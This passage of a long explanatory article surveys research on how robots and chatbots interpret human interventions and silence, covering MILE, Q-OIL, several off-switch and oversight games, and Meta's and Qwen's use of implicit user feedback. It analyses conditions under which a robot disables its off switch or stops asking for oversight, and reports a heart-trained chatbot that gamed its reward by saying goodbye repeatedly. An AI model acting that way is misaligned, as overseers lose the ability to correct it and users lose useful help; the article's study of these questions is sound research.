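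The formula measures the supervisor's gain from taking over by what she can do herself, not by the best possible action. This suits a supervisor who is clumsy with the controls, because she has less to gain by taking over and so will tolerate worse behaviour from the robot.

The robot doesn't know Q, but under the Boltzmann formula the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities:

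Q(a) − Q(a′) = ln π(a) − ln π(a′)

Here π(a) is the probability that her policy assigns to action a. The robot can therefore learn her policy directly, without a reward function.

In an invented example, a supervisor at the controls would steer around a glass jar 95 per cent of the time and a plastic one 70 per cent of the time, and would otherwise go straight ahead.

| Situation | Takes over if c = 1 | Takes over if c = 3 |
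|---|---|---|
| Glass jar, 80% sure the robot will hit it | 87% | 25% |
| Plastic jar, 80% sure the robot will hit it | 30% | 0.7% |
| Glass jar, 10% sure the robot will hit it | 23% | 0.3% |

This calculation does not include the robot's actual next movement. If the supervisor trusts the robot, she will probably do nothing even when it is about to smash the jar, and her inaction will be evidence about her trust.

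MILE trains a policy network and a mental model network together. The policy learns what the supervisor would do and later controls the robot. The mental model estimates what she expects the robot to do. The training loss for continuous movements has two equally weighted parts. The first compares the predicted chance of a takeover with what happened at each step, including steps when she did not take over, and adjusts both networks. The second uses only the steps when she was in control and makes the policy more likely to choose her actions.

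On a quiet step, training can therefore lower the predicted chance of a takeover in two ways. It can make the policy favour the actions she was expecting, which treats the robot's behaviour as good, or it can change the mental model so that it has her expecting better actions, which treats her as trusting. The first part of the loss doesn't require the mental model to match what the robot does. In the experiment with a real arm, Korkmaz and Bıyık first trained the mental model on three runs that the person had also watched, which gave it a sensible starting point.

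After one round of training on a handful of runs, MILE did best or tied for best in all four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. A longer test on the drawer and the peg had 20 rounds of one run each. By the tenth round, MILE matched the expert that supplied the interventions, and it then did better, while the other methods mostly fell short.

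*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced one of those rival methods. It trains the robot to repeat both the person's corrections and the actions the robot took when the person didn't intervene, weighting the two differently. This is the most favourable interpretation of inaction, because it treats leaving the robot alone as a demonstration of what to do.

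However, the simulated supervisors followed MILE's formula, with an expert policy in place of the person's policy. The simulations therefore show how much a robot can learn when people behave as MILE assumes. The competing methods had to learn from the same supervisors, whose behaviour fitted MILE's assumptions rather than those methods' own.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also set c by hand, choosing values that kept interventions below 30 per cent in the simulations. They used 3 for the spacecraft, between 60 and 150 for the three simulated arm tasks and 70 for the real arm. These values aren't comparable as amounts of effort because the scale of the log probabilities differs between tasks, so they also adjusted the spread of the normal curve. On the real arm, the spread was 100, which implies that a supervisor with nothing to gain (D = 0) would still take over on 24 per cent of steps. In practice,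 c sets the overall rate of interventions and doesn't measure the effort of intervening.

Takeovers alone can't separate c from D, but MILE's data also include the corrections. If people correct a robot as the Boltzmann formula predicts, their corrections show how strongly they prefer one action to another, and the rate of takeovers could then be used to estimate c. This would work only if the corrections were good.

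A real robot arm learned to put an octagonal block through the matching hole while a person supervised. MILE reached an 80 per cent success rate after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods improved little. A separate study tested the formula itself with ten participants aged 20 to 28, who supervised the same task. They intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time, which was more than the limit in the simulations. Always predicting "no intervention" would therefore have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. MILE predicted interventions more accurately than this baseline and than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

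This is evidence that the formula captures something about people, though only for ten young adults and one task. The participants had also just watched the robot make three attempts, so they probably had a fair idea of what it would do. The method assumes that people have such an idea, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation. Another limitation is that the formula accounts only for the current situation. A person may hold back to see whether the robot recovers, or wait until it fails in a way she can fix.

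### When people actually took over

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* observed in 2020 that people tend to intervene when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in a task, and hand back control once it is through. A robot can spend a long time at a bottleneck without any individual movement being bad.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Q-OIL*. Eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

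The researchers also trained a near-perfect policy for each task and used it to estimate the value, V, of every situation. The only reward was for finishing, so V measures how close the robot is to success. They then compared whether people take over because of a lack of recent progress or because of a bad current action. For every participant, the robot had made less progress over the steps before a takeover than at other times. People took over after V had levelled off or fallen. The robot's current action was about as good at takeovers as at other times, whereas it should have been worse if people were reacting to bad actions.

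Arithmetic partly explains the contrast. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by 1 per cent, so most single actions look nearly perfect. Nine wasted steps leave the value nearly 9 per cent below where it should be. The result suggests that people respond to the total of the small faults that make up a stall. In the model of Baur and colleagues, annoyance builds up with each shortfall, but the formulas in RLIF and MILE do not include such a build-up.

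The wording of the task may also have contributed. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making "insufficient progress". If they had been told to do this, the study partly shows that they followed instructions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of takeovers. At each step t, it compares the current value with the value k steps earlier:

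V(t) − V(t − k) < δ

The simulated supervisor takes over with a higher probability if the change is below the threshold δ, and with a lower one otherwise. The researchers searched for the k and δ that best predicted real takeovers across all people and tasks, and chose k = 9 steps and δ = −0.158 for everyone.

Because the threshold is negative, the value has to fall, not just stop rising. For example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.44 takes the robot from about 51 steps short of success to about 81. That is more like dropping the mug than getting stuck, so "stalled progress" slightly understates what the fitted model detects.

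On data set aside for testing, 17.5 per cent of the takeovers the model predicted were real, and it caught 61 per cent of all real takeovers. For a model that looked for poor single actions, the figures were 11 and 45 per cent. A third model guessed at random, at the same rate as people took over, and its score implies that people took over on about 8.4 per cent of the test steps. The other figures in this table are derived from these results.

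| What the model looks for | Steps where it predicts a takeover | Real takeover rate on those steps | Real rate on other steps | A quiet step favours "no problem" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor single action | 33% | 11% | 7% | 1.05 to 1 |
| A lack of progress | 29% | 17.5% | 5% | 1.16 to 1 |

Progress is the better predictor of a takeover, but even when progress was poor, supervisors did nothing on more than 80 per cent of steps. A single step without a takeover is therefore almost no evidence that things were going well. Many such steps together are not necessarily stronger evidence, because they may not be independent.

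The paper also tests whether the model can replace people in comparisons of learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, 48 runs in total, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0), while those that responded to poor actions or intervened at random matched it less closely.

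A random ordering of the six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking exactly, so the agreement is probably not a coincidence. However, the human ranking is uncertain because it comes from only four people and two tasks. Two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method. Another two didn't learn much from the human supervisors in the time allowed, so their order at the bottom means little. Matching the ranking also doesn't establish that the model takes over at the right moments, and with a hit rate of 17.5 per cent, it usually doesn't.

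### Poor corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how well people acted once they had control. They compared the number of steps the task would take after the person's action with the number after the best available action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations that people had given from the start. In 30 per cent of interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases.

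Some of these results are less bad than they sound, because the measure compares people with a single reference policy. Someone who prefers to grasp an object from the left will score poorly if that policy grasps from the right. Even so, the figures contradict Losey and colleagues' assumption that every correction is an improvement, at least for people steering an arm with a small desktop controller. Poor corrections also make c harder to estimate, because a clumsy movement would look like a weak preference.

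Poor corrections may also help explain late interventions. If taking over often makes things worse, D is small even when the robot is doing badly, and waiting is sensible. The study can't separate this explanation from slow reactions, the effort of taking over, or hope that the robot will recover.

Q-OIL's own learning method avoids relying too heavily on either kind of evidence. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions people take during an intervention, which encourages it to explore toward those actions, but it uses the ordinary reward for finishing to determine what works. Reinforcement learning would normally pass some of the bonus back to earlier steps, and the robot would learn to get stuck to be rescued. The method prevents this by keeping a second estimate of value that never includes the bonus. With real supervisors, it learned faster than the methods it was compared with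 and needed fewer interventions.

### The quiet steps before a takeover

The methods would interpret the mug run as follows.

| Method | First 80 steps | 20 steps against the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from pushes | No information | No information |
| "Good enough" limits | Good enough | Bad, if the designer chose the right fraction |
| RLIF | Some blame, which other runs can remove | More blame |
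| MILE | She expected acceptable actions | She expected acceptable actions, until the takeover |
| Q-OIL | No information | No information |

MILE models effort most explicitly, but it is also the most easily misled by a late intervention, because it treats each step without an intervention as a separate decision. Suppose a supervisor watches a robot struggle for nine steps and takes over on the tenth. With the kitchen ratios for a cost of 1, a learner that treated each step separately would multiply nine ratios of 1.96 for her inaction and divide by 28 for the takeover. The result would be about 15 to 1 in favour of her having liked what the robot was doing.

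A supervisor's silence just before a takeover therefore shouldn't count as approval. Someone who intervenes after a stall has usually seen the problem develop, so the takeover is evidence against all the steps in that stretch. A learner can allow for this by treating the wait and the takeover as one observation, for example that the supervisor tolerated the behaviour for nine steps and then intervened. It would then need an estimate of how long people usually wait. The nine-step window fitted eight experienced operators watching a simulated arm, and someone who only glances at the robot while eating breakfast might take far longer.

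Spencer and colleagues cut out the steps before each takeover, but this solves only part of the problem. Suppose the mug had slipped free after 15 steps against the shelf, just before the supervisor reached for the controls. Without a takeover, there would be nothing to cut, and the record would contain 15 bad steps to which nobody objected.

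## Off switches and oversight that cost something to use

In the models of takeovers, the robot acts and the supervisor has to catch its mistakes. A robot could instead show her its plan and wait, so she can stop it before it acts. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how well her response, or lack of one, reflects what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice with two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get her the most value, and it moves first, with three options:

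- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. She gets U.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either switches it off and gets 0, or does nothing and gets U.

Her gain from objecting, D, is therefore −U. A rational person switches the robot off when U is negative and otherwise lets it continue, so waiting gives her the better of U and 0. Neither of the robot's other options can do better than this, and waiting is strictly better than both if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

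Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the robot waits, she stops it half the time, and the actions she allows are worth 5 on average, so waiting is worth 2.5.

The argument depends on her choice tracking U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be a mixture of acting and switching off, so it couldn't beat the better of the two.

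### When she makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because its information about what to do is fairly good and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

In a simple version, suppose an action will gain the person 10 or lose her 10, and the robot is 90 per cent sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 8 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 8.5 if she decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, but only 7 if she does so 20 per cent of the time. The robot should wait if she is wrong less often than its own best guess would be, which here means less than 10 per cent of the time.

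In practice, people are less likely to err when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the Boltzmann formula (their β is the inverse of the one used here) and a normal distribution for U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is then

σ² · S − |μ| · P(override)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U, and S is how sharply, on average, the chance that she allows the action rises with U. She overrides the robot when she does the opposite of what it would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were random.

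If the robot is certain about U, σ² is 0 and only the loss remains, so it prefers not to wait if it thinks the human might err. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. A robot that was too unsure deferred more but produced less value.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula with five numbers. These are the chance p that the action is good, its average value G if it is good, the average harm H if it is bad, and the chances that she decides correctly in each case, r₊ and r₋. Then

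value of waiting = p · r₊ · G − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · H

(The theorem as printed has r₋ in the last term, but its proof has 1 − r₋, which is correct.) Acting at once is better than waiting only if the good she would wrongly block outweighs the harm she would rightly stop:

p · (1 − r₊) · G > (1 − p) · r₋ · H

A cost of switching off makes objections rarer whether the action is good or bad, as in the kitchen example. This raises r₊ and lowers r₋, so having two rates is useful here.

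### When the switch is a nuisance to use

Neither paper includes a cost for switching the robot off. In the illustration with U between −10 and 10, if switching off costs a perfectly rational person 4, she does it only when U is below −4. Her inaction then shows only that U is above −4, whereas without the cost it would show that U is above 0.

| Cost of switching off | She stops the robot if U is below | Average value of actions she allows | Share of allowed actions that are harmful | Waiting is worth |
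|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | 29% | 0.9 |
| 8 | −8 | 1 | 44% | 0.1 |
| 10 | never | 0 | 50% | 0 |

If using the off switch costs her 4, she allows 70 per cent of actions, with an average value of 3, and stops the other 30 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.9. A robot that thinks the switch is free would expect waiting to be worth 2.5 and would believe that everything she allowed was good for her.

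Waiting is still better than acting at once. The human uses the switch only when losing 4 is better than living with the result, so she gets the higher of U and −4, which is never worse than U. So the robot has no reason to disable its off switch just because the switch is hard to reach. If using the switch lost her 10 instead, she would never use it, and the two options would be equal.

The cost does change how waiting compares with the robot's third option, switching itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −15 to 5, so the action is probably bad. If the switch is free to use, waiting is worth about 0.6, so the robot should wait. If using it costs her 4, waiting is worth about −2, because she would often have to stop the robot. The robot should then switch itself off, even though a quarter of such actions would have been good.

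The example also shows a limitation of the five-number formula. Here p is 0.5, G and H are both 5, r₊ is 1 and r₋ is 0.6. Before subtracting the cost of switching the robot off, the formula gives waiting a value of 1.5, but the true value is 2.1. The formula uses the average for all harms, 5, but she lets through only the mild ones, which average 2. The five numbers are therefore sufficient only if her chance of erring doesn't depend on how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any pattern of human error.

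How long her permission lasts also matters. If the robot will repeat an allowed action ten times without asking again, and she knows this, she would switch it off whenever U is below −0.4, because doing so once prevents all ten repetitions. Less than 4 per cent of the actions she allowed would then be harmful. If she thinks she is allowing a single action, 29 per cent of allowed actions are still harmful, and the robot does each of them ten times.

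All of this depends on the robot having a sensible model of her. If its beliefs wrongly rule out any U below −4, it will see no benefit in keeping a switch that costs 4 to use. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Carey's reply to the off-switch game, which raises this kind of objection. Carey argues that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, without needing all of the robot's beliefs and its model of reward to be right.

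### When asking has a price

She incurs the cost c only if she objects. Asking may also burden her whatever she decides, for example by taking up time to read the request. That burden comes before she chooses, so it affects whether the robot should ask but not what the robot can infer from her inaction.

Suppose U is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 15, so acting at once is worth 5 on average. If switching off carries no penalty, asking first is worth about 5.6, so the robot should ask unless the penalty for asking is more than about 0.6. If switching off carries a penalty of 4, asking first is worth only 5.025, and a penalty of just 0.1 for asking makes acting at once the better choice. With either of these penalties alone, the robot should still ask.

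Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a penalty of this kind. The person first sends the robot a message with some of her preferences, such as which of two risottos she likes better. The robot uses them to estimate how much she would like a new recipe compared with her usual one. It then makes the new recipe, does nothing, or defers to her.

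When messages are free, the results match those of the original game:

| | She is rational | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is certain what she wants** | Deferring is never worse than deciding alone | Deferring is never best |
| **Robot is uncertain** | Deferring is always best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

Deferring requires an extra message. If messages have a cost, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot defers to a rational person only if the expected improvement in the decision at least equals the cost of the extra message.

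Benavoli and colleagues count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That is a strong interpretation, because a robot can put a mug away without asking and still leave its switch within reach. In their model, a robot that is certain of a person's preferences is also right about them, so it does no harm by going ahead. The danger is a robot that is certain but wrong. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

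They conclude that someone who values the off switch shouldn't penalise messages to the robot. But reading a request still takes time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework in which a robot works towards a reward that only the person knows. It finds that a small departure from any of three assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction: that human feedback is free, that the person is rational, and that the game is played once.

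Waiting can also have drawbacks unrelated to the person's effort. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents remain willing to accept oversight when several of them interact. If each agent expects the others to act without consulting anyone, it may lose out to them by waiting.

### The Oversight Game

So far, the human has decided whether to object after the robot asks, but a busy supervisor may have to decide whether to pay attention before she knows whether there is anything to look at. Overman and Bayati (2025) model this over many steps in *The Oversight Game*. They start with a trained agent whose behaviour is fixed and add a layer that controls when a human can change its actions. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses to play (act alone) or ask. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or oversee. She can replace the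 action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

The human can't override an agent that plays (acts without asking), because the model is meant for settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible. Her inaction when the agent plays is therefore no evidence about what she wants. It could be evidence only when the agent has asked and she chooses to trust it.

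In the version that Overman and Bayati use for most of their results, the agent and the human receive the same reward. It subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action, a cost whenever the agent asks, and another cost whenever the human chooses to oversee, even if the agent did not ask.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in some situation. If the agent does at least as well by switching, the human does no worse. The theorem needs two assumptions:

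1. The game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes behaviour, that player's own value and Φ change by the same amount.
2. Asking is a burden. The part of the human's value that Φ leaves out doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

The human's value is Φ plus the leftover part from the second assumption. If the agent does no worse by switching, Φ doesn't fall. The leftover part doesn't fall either, so the human's value doesn't fall.

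The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. When both players have the same reward, the theorem shows only that what is good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as specifications that a designer should build in, and also prove weaker results for cases where the rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the loss could be as high as 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their first experiment.

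Her "value" in the theorem also includes the effort she saves, so an agent that stops asking can leave her with worse outcomes, as long as avoiding the interruptions saves her enough effort to outweigh the loss.

A second theorem covers the shared-reward version. If some pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action, then one such pair has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower it further by changing strategy alone while staying safe. However, this doesn't rule out other stable outcomes. Suppose a step has a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe action, overseeing always prevents it, and each interaction cost is 0.1, as in the same experiment. The average rewards are:

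| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −5 | −5.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the agent asks and the supervisor oversees. But they can settle into playing and trusting, at −5 a step, because the agent only loses by asking if the supervisor always trusts, and she only loses by overseeing if the agent always plays. In this example, the agent benefits from asking only if she oversees more than 2 per cent of the time. If she stops overseeing, an agent that learns alongside her will also learn to stop asking.

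This outcome did not occur in the experiments. In the first, lava appeared in three places on a grid after the agent had learned its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so she corrected the agent with a random safe move. At first, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time, well above the 2 per cent in the example. The share of unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the two settled on intervening about 28 per cent of the time.

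The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had to use tools on vague instructions, such as placing a first trade without being told what to buy. Two language models learned the roles of agent and human. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent. These results show that two learners can coordinate when mistakes carry a large penalty and oversight a small one. The experiment did not test whether a tired person would keep overseeing, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real supervisors to future work.

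### What the operator cannot see

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth to her. But a robot that has just inspected a shelf may know more than she does about the action's consequences. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the Oversight Game to the case where only the human knows what she values and only the robot knows whether its proposal is sound.

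Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The operator on the floor can't see the shelf brackets. If they are sound, the likely result is a faster pick, and the action is worth +430 to her on average. If a bracket is about to give way, there is a 70 per cent chance that the stack topples, and the average is −840. She thinks the chance of a hazard is 30 per cent, so the action looks worthwhile:

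0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

This time the bracket is faulty, and the robot's sensors have detected the fault. Asking costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing. But if she doesn't treat a request as a warning, she'll rely on her own estimate of +49 and trust the robot. The robot can predict this, so it has no reason to ask. It goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous, and she doesn't object.

The operator didn't intervene because she couldn't see the bracket. The model also allows for a second kind of operator, who would never prefer a shutdown, even with a faulty bracket. At a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, both kinds would trust the robot, so willingness to trust it is no evidence of which kind she is (the likelihood ratio is 1). A learner that assumed she could see the bracket would wrongly infer that she doesn't mind toppled racks.

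If overseeing costs her c, an operator who relies on her own estimate steps in only when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above

(430 + c) / (430 + 840)

With no cost, this threshold is about 34 per cent, which explains why she trusts the robot at 30. A cost of 100 raises it to about 42 per cent. If she thought the chance was 40 per cent, she'd expect the action to lose her 78 but would still let it go ahead, because stopping it would cost 100.

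### When a request works as a warning

If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this, she learns from a request that the bracket is faulty. She then compares a certain loss of 840 with the cost of overseeing, instead of comparing her estimate of +49 with zero, so she steps in at any cost below 840. Her earlier belief about the chance of a hazard no longer affects her decision. Tong calls such a request credible, and attributes the avoidable harm in the example to its absence.

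The robot still has to decide whether asking is worth 100, because it doesn't know which kind of operator it has. It should ask if the chance that she minds a toppled rack is above

100 / (840 − c)

The threshold for asking to be worthwhile is a 12 per cent chance if overseeing is free and 23 per cent if it costs 400. The chance in the example is 50 per cent, so asking is worthwhile in both cases. But the policy's average benefit, including occasions with no hazard, falls from 96 to 36 when overseeing costs 400.

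False alarms also do more harm when overseeing has a cost. To extend Tong's example, suppose the robot asks whenever it finds a hazard and also some fraction of the time when the rack is sound, and the operator knows that fraction.

| Cost of overseeing | She steps in if the chance of a hazard is above | She acts on a request if the robot asks on fewer than this share of safe occasions |
|---|---|---|
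| 0 | 34% | 84% |
| 100 | 42% | 60% |
| 400 | 65% | 23% |

If overseeing takes no effort, an operator will act on requests even from a robot that asks for oversight very readily, because her estimate was already close to the threshold for acting. If overseeing takes a lot of effort, she ignores the same requests. Her inaction then doesn't show that the rack is safe or that she doesn't mind it falling.

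A credible warning also makes the operator's inaction informative. Once she knows about the bracket, she will stop the robot if she minds and let it continue if she doesn't. If she makes no mistakes and overseeing costs less than 840, trusting the robot after a warning shows that she doesn't mind.

Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which an operator who ignores requests can still learn from results. In the warehouse, a faulty bracket produces a toppled stack or a dropped item 90 per cent of the time, so she would learn quickly, but only after at least one accident. Alternatively, she may take a request into account only from the next round onwards. The robot then bears the cost of a first warning that she doesn't act on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the threshold for asking from a 12 per cent chance of her minding to about 13 per cent. That threshold compares asking in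 every hazardous round with never asking, and Tong leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem. The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes that both sides want the same outcome, so the robot has no motive to raise false alarms or hide real ones.

### Choosing what to ask about

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that when each side knows something the other doesn't, even a robot that shares the person's goals may do better by sometimes acting without her. In their example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

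| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she learns nothing about the code from a request. On version 1.0 she expects −1 from running the code and stops it, and on version 2.0 she expects +2 and lets it run. The average over all four cases is 1. The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She answers requests the same way as before, but the average rises to 1.75 because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, which gains +3.

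*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents (2025)* avoids this trade-off by ranking the robot's objectives. Deferring to people and keeping the switch accessible come before the task, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. The paper proves that such a robot always accepts correction in the one-round version of this game. In the file example, a robot that always asked would get 1 instead of 1.75.

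Giving the person more information doesn't necessarily make the robot ask more. In a variant by Garber and colleagues with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot asks about both kinds of code if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but runs one kind without asking if she can see the whole number. The average outcome improves from 1 to 1.33, but she supervises the robot less.

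They assume that people lose nothing by giving feedback. If switching off did involve a loss, the robot would have another reason to be selective about when it asks. Suppose, as an illustration added here, that she loses 2 by stopping the code. If the robot always asks, she never stops it, because on version 1.0 she expects to lose only 1 by letting it run. The average falls to 0.5, the same as if the robot never asked. If it asks only about modern code, and she knows this, she can infer from a request on version 1.0 that she would lose 5 by letting the code run. She stops it and loses 2 instead, and the average is 1.25.

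Garber and colleagues also study a person who, much like Tong's operator, ignores what the robot's decision to ask implies. They consider her realistic because experiments on strategic games suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. In the file example, ignoring the implication makes no difference when stopping the code is free, since she stops it on version 1.0 either way. When stopping it costs 2, she still expects running it to lose her only 1, so she lets the modern code run on version 1.0, and it crashes her computer.

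## Missing feedback from users of chatbots and coding agents

The off-switch models describe one person deciding about one action. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' behaviour has millions of replies to learn from, most of which drew no reaction. The company has to decide how to treat a missing reaction before it can use those replies. Two AI developers, Meta and the Qwen Team, made that decision very differently.

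### No heart counts as 0

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, and formally defined 0 as negative feedback. They then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

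Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. If users like half of all replies and put hearts only on those, they react to one in 500 of the replies they like. A reply they like then has no heart 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for one they dislike. A missing heart therefore favours "disliked" by only 1.002 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If replies without hearts are labelled 0, about half of the replies with that label are ones the user liked.

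The labels still predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The problem comes from using the score to measure satisfaction. The chance of a heart is the chance that the user likes the reply multiplied by the chance that she reacts to a reply she likes, and training can raise either.

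In this case, it seems to have raised both. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 28 per cent, to about 1.28 per 1,000 replies, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. But the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

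Refusals had the opposite problem. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

Hearts have some connection with satisfaction. A new user's odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8 per cent higher when the share of replies she hearted on her first day was ten percentage points higher. This supports treating a heart as positive feedback, but it doesn't justify treating a missing heart as negative feedback.

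### Moving on counts as neutral

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, worked with 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its own company and a coding assistant. A language model read each of the engineer's messages and labelled it as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on what the assistant had just done. The instructions for labelling include these cases:

| The engineer's next message | Label | Reason |
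|---|---|---|
| Asks for a new feature | Neutral | Nothing suggests that she reviewed the last one |
| "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" | Neutral | "Okay" only marks a change of task |
| Asks for an extra field in the data structure the assistant designed | Positive | She is building on its work |
| Pastes an error from running the assistant's code, with no comment | Negative | The code failed |

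The labelling model had to cite words from the message as evidence and choose neutral if the signal was ambiguous. Of the messages after each conversation's opening request, it labelled 76.6 per cent neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive.

According to the paper, people give little praise because they usually go straight to the next request when the assistant has done well. If so, moving on is weak evidence of approval, which a neutral label discards. In conversations that the labelling model marked as successful, an average of 7.6 per cent of messages were negative, compared with 60.8 per cent in failed ones. A message without a complaint is therefore roughly 2.4 times as likely in a successful conversation as in a failed one. The true figure may be lower, because the same model labelled both the messages and the outcomes.

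The neutral label also affects training. The method, Span-KTO, uses the ratio between the probability the new model gives each stretch of the assistant's output and the probability the original model gave it. Training pushes this ratio up for positive stretches and down for negative ones. For neutral stretches, the model learns to reproduce the text. Training therefore treats about three quarters of the labelled work as a demonstration because the engineer didn't comment on it, much as the remote teleoperation method treated steps without an intervention.

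On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model trained this way fixed 59.8 per cent, against 54.2 per cent for a model that learned to reproduce everything. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1 and 14.8 per cent. Both models imitated the neutral stretches, so the results support using the explicit verdicts but don't test whether imitation is the right response to silence. Imitating the neutral stretches may do little harm. In a simpler method that only changed the weight of each stretch, giving the negative stretches no weight lowered the average score from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, so the model learned something even from work that engineers had rejected.

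Each response is labelled from the message that follows it, so the last response in a conversation never gets a label. With 535,737 rounds in 125,528 conversations, these final responses make up about 23 per cent of the total. The labelling model classed 1 per cent of conversations as abandoned, and in the paper's examples the engineer says she is giving up. If she had simply closed the window, there would be no feedback on the response that made her give up.

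### ImplicitRM: liking a reply and deciding to react

Instead of choosing a label by rule, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate what each missing reaction means. They use copying a reply as their main example of a reaction. Their model, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a reply if she likes it and is also inclined to act:

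copied = likes × acts

People often copy factual answers they like, but they rarely copy chatty replies, however much they enjoy them. Not being copied should therefore count more heavily against a factual answer than against a chatty reply.

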